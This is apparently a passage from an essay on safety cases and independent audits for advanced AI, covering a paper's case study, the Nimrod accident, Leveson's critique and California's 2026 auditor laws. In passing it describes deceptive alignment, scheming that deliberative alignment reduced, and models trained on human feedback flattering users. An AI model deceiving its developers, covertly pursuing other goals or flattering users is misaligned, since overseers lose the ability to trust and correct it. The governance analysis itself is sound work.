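Several of the paper's criticisms bear on how safety cases go out of date. In one published template, evidence directly supports a claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough, so a later engineer can't tell which changes would matter. Other researchers propose separate safety cases for separate stages, such as a model's initial training. The paper objects that this hides how decisions at one stage affect the next. It also rejects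 the idea that arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, since a more capable model may need a more careful organisation.

The paper's case study uses Goal Structuring Notation, the type of diagram Kelly and McDermid use. The main claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The diagram places two hazards below this claim: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the argument covers development, deployment and the period after deployment.

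A separate example follows the weapons hazard through a series of precautions. A model learns about dangerous topics from its training data, and the developer can't remove them all. The developer therefore uses human feedback to train the model to refuse harmful requests. Some harmful requests will still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A designated "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The risk owner may also have to accept that training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users.

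This approach would help with change control because it links each precaution to a hazard and a stage of development. A developer that changed its training data would know which part of the argument to check first.

The case study illustrates the method and doesn't assess a real system. It covers only two hazards, and its evidence comes from published research on different models. It also doesn't take a changed model through the diagram, so it can't show whether the method would expose a claim that is no longer valid. For example, it cites a result that deliberative alignment reduced scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the wrong goals, from over 10% to under 1%. That result describes the models in the original experiment, and a developer would have to measure the rate again for a new model.

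The paper's treatment of extreme harm is also incomplete. Engineers usually assess risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, and the paper notes that even a negligible chance of human extinction would then look like an infinite risk. It suggests that the British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable eases this problem, because a company may stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they achieved. If the harm is infinite, however, no finite cost is disproportionate, so somebody still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

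### The Nimrod and confirmation bias

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. A safety case may encourage this confirmation bias by starting from the conclusion.

The loss of the RAF Nimrod in 2006 is the best-known example. Fuel leaked onto a hot pipe and caught fire in a part of the aircraft with no automatic fire suppression. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

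In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers that the Nimrod safety case had left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The manufacturer wrote the case without involving the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base. An outside company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser, so appointing one isn't enough to prevent this kind of failure.

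Haddon-Cave nevertheless called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" to focus people on managing risk instead of assuming safety. He also wanted them written in-house with the people who operate the equipment. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. In AI, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. Anthropic publishes risk reports, but METR found its August report inadequate for ruling out misalignment, so a different title doesn't guarantee a stronger argument.

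#### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts that regulators should rely on safety cases at all. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, compared them with other types of regulation. She later summarised her objections for a mailing list of safety engineers in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014):

- Confirmation bias affects the reviewers of a safety case as well as its authors.
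- Regulators can't be experts in every type of argument that a company might choose.
- Reviewing such arguments takes more staff than many governments can provide. Norway had about 100 specialists overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the US had about 60 inspectors for 3,500.
- Few objective studies have tested whether safety cases work better than other approaches.

Leveson prefers prescriptive regulation, in which companies follow procedures based on past experience. She argued in a later message that this avoids confirmation bias because the company doesn't choose what to tell the regulator.

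A hypothetical example shows how much the bias can matter. Suppose an inspector thinks a system has a 70% chance of being safe. The developer's engineers look mainly for supporting evidence, so they can produce a convincing case 95% of the time if the system is safe and 80% of the time if it isn't. A convincing case should then raise the inspector's estimate only to 73%. Now suppose a separate team tries to prove the system unsafe, and would fail 90% of the time if it is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't. If that team fails, the estimate should rise from 70% to 88%.

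Other engineers on the mailing list challenged Leveson's alternative. Peter Ladkin asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't badly affect the specialists who certify civil aircraft. Tracy White pointed out that a company under prescriptive rules can say it completed the required tasks without explaining why they were sufficient for its product. The Boeing 737 MAX later showed that aircraft certification has the problem too, since Boeing followed the established process and still left its safety assessment out of date. Its two crashes show that prescribed procedures leave room for a company to confirm what it already believes, although civil aviation's overall safety record remains excellent.

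Prescriptive rules also depend on experience, and developers of advanced AI don't have decades of accidents to learn from. Regulators could prescribe parts of the work now, such as logging every test or checking that a test environment is isolated, but they couldn't yet write a list of steps that would make a new model safe.

Leveson's concern about staff numbers applies less to AI because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Her concern about expertise applies more, since governments have to compete with those companies for the people who understand the models.

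Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases because they rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. They accept, however, that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recommends that authors also examine why a system may be unsafe, and a participant in the 2014 discussion suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review.

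The same bias can affect change control, because an engineer who already believes a system is safe will find it easy to call a change harmless. A reviewer whose job is to prove the engineer wrong should therefore examine a sample of those decisions. Abandoning change control would be worse. Leveson's slides on *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* list the assumption that a system stays the same throughout its life as one reason safety work is often not cost-effective.

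### California's laws on AI auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on independent AI assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quoted Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, despite the article's headline.

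Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. From 2029, AB 1405 allows only state-registered auditors to audit the controls an AI company needs to comply with California law. These auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a second, voluntary tier for "independent verification organizations", which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks.

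Developers have some incentive to volunteer for an audit under SB 813. If someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts may count it in the company's favour, though the exact effect is unclear.

The independence rules are weaker than the NRC's 1982 criteria in one respect. An auditor may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, was responsible at the developer for the subject of the audit. After that, the person can audit the same work. The NRC's criteria excluded anyone who had ever been involved in the activities under review.

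An audit under AB 1405 could also check process rather than substance, the fault Haddon-Cave found in safety case audits. The audit report must describe whether the developer followed its internal safety standards, but a developer can fully comply with poor standards. The report must also describe the audit's limitations, where a careful auditor could list changes that would make the findings out of date, such as a new tool or a new group of users.

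OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane wrote that the recent jump in AI capabilities had led the company to reconsider some bills it had not previously endorsed. OpenAI would prefer Congress to make independent technical assessments mandatory nationwide, with common standards for assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. A federal requirement would fill the largest gap in the California laws, because the developers with the weakest safety arguments have the least reason to volunteer for an audit.

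On 18 September, Newsom signed an executive order that brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year. The state now has to publish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and open the register of auditors that year. (Mondaq gives both May and December as the deadline for the register.)

The order also gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend, with help from national experts, whether to go further. One option was to place independent verifiers inside the leading AI companies, much as the NRC stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Others were independent verification of the companies' risk assessments, wider incident reporting and a government-verified "kill switch" for the most capable models. The order called only for recommendations on these measures, so it did not give California the power to shut down a model.
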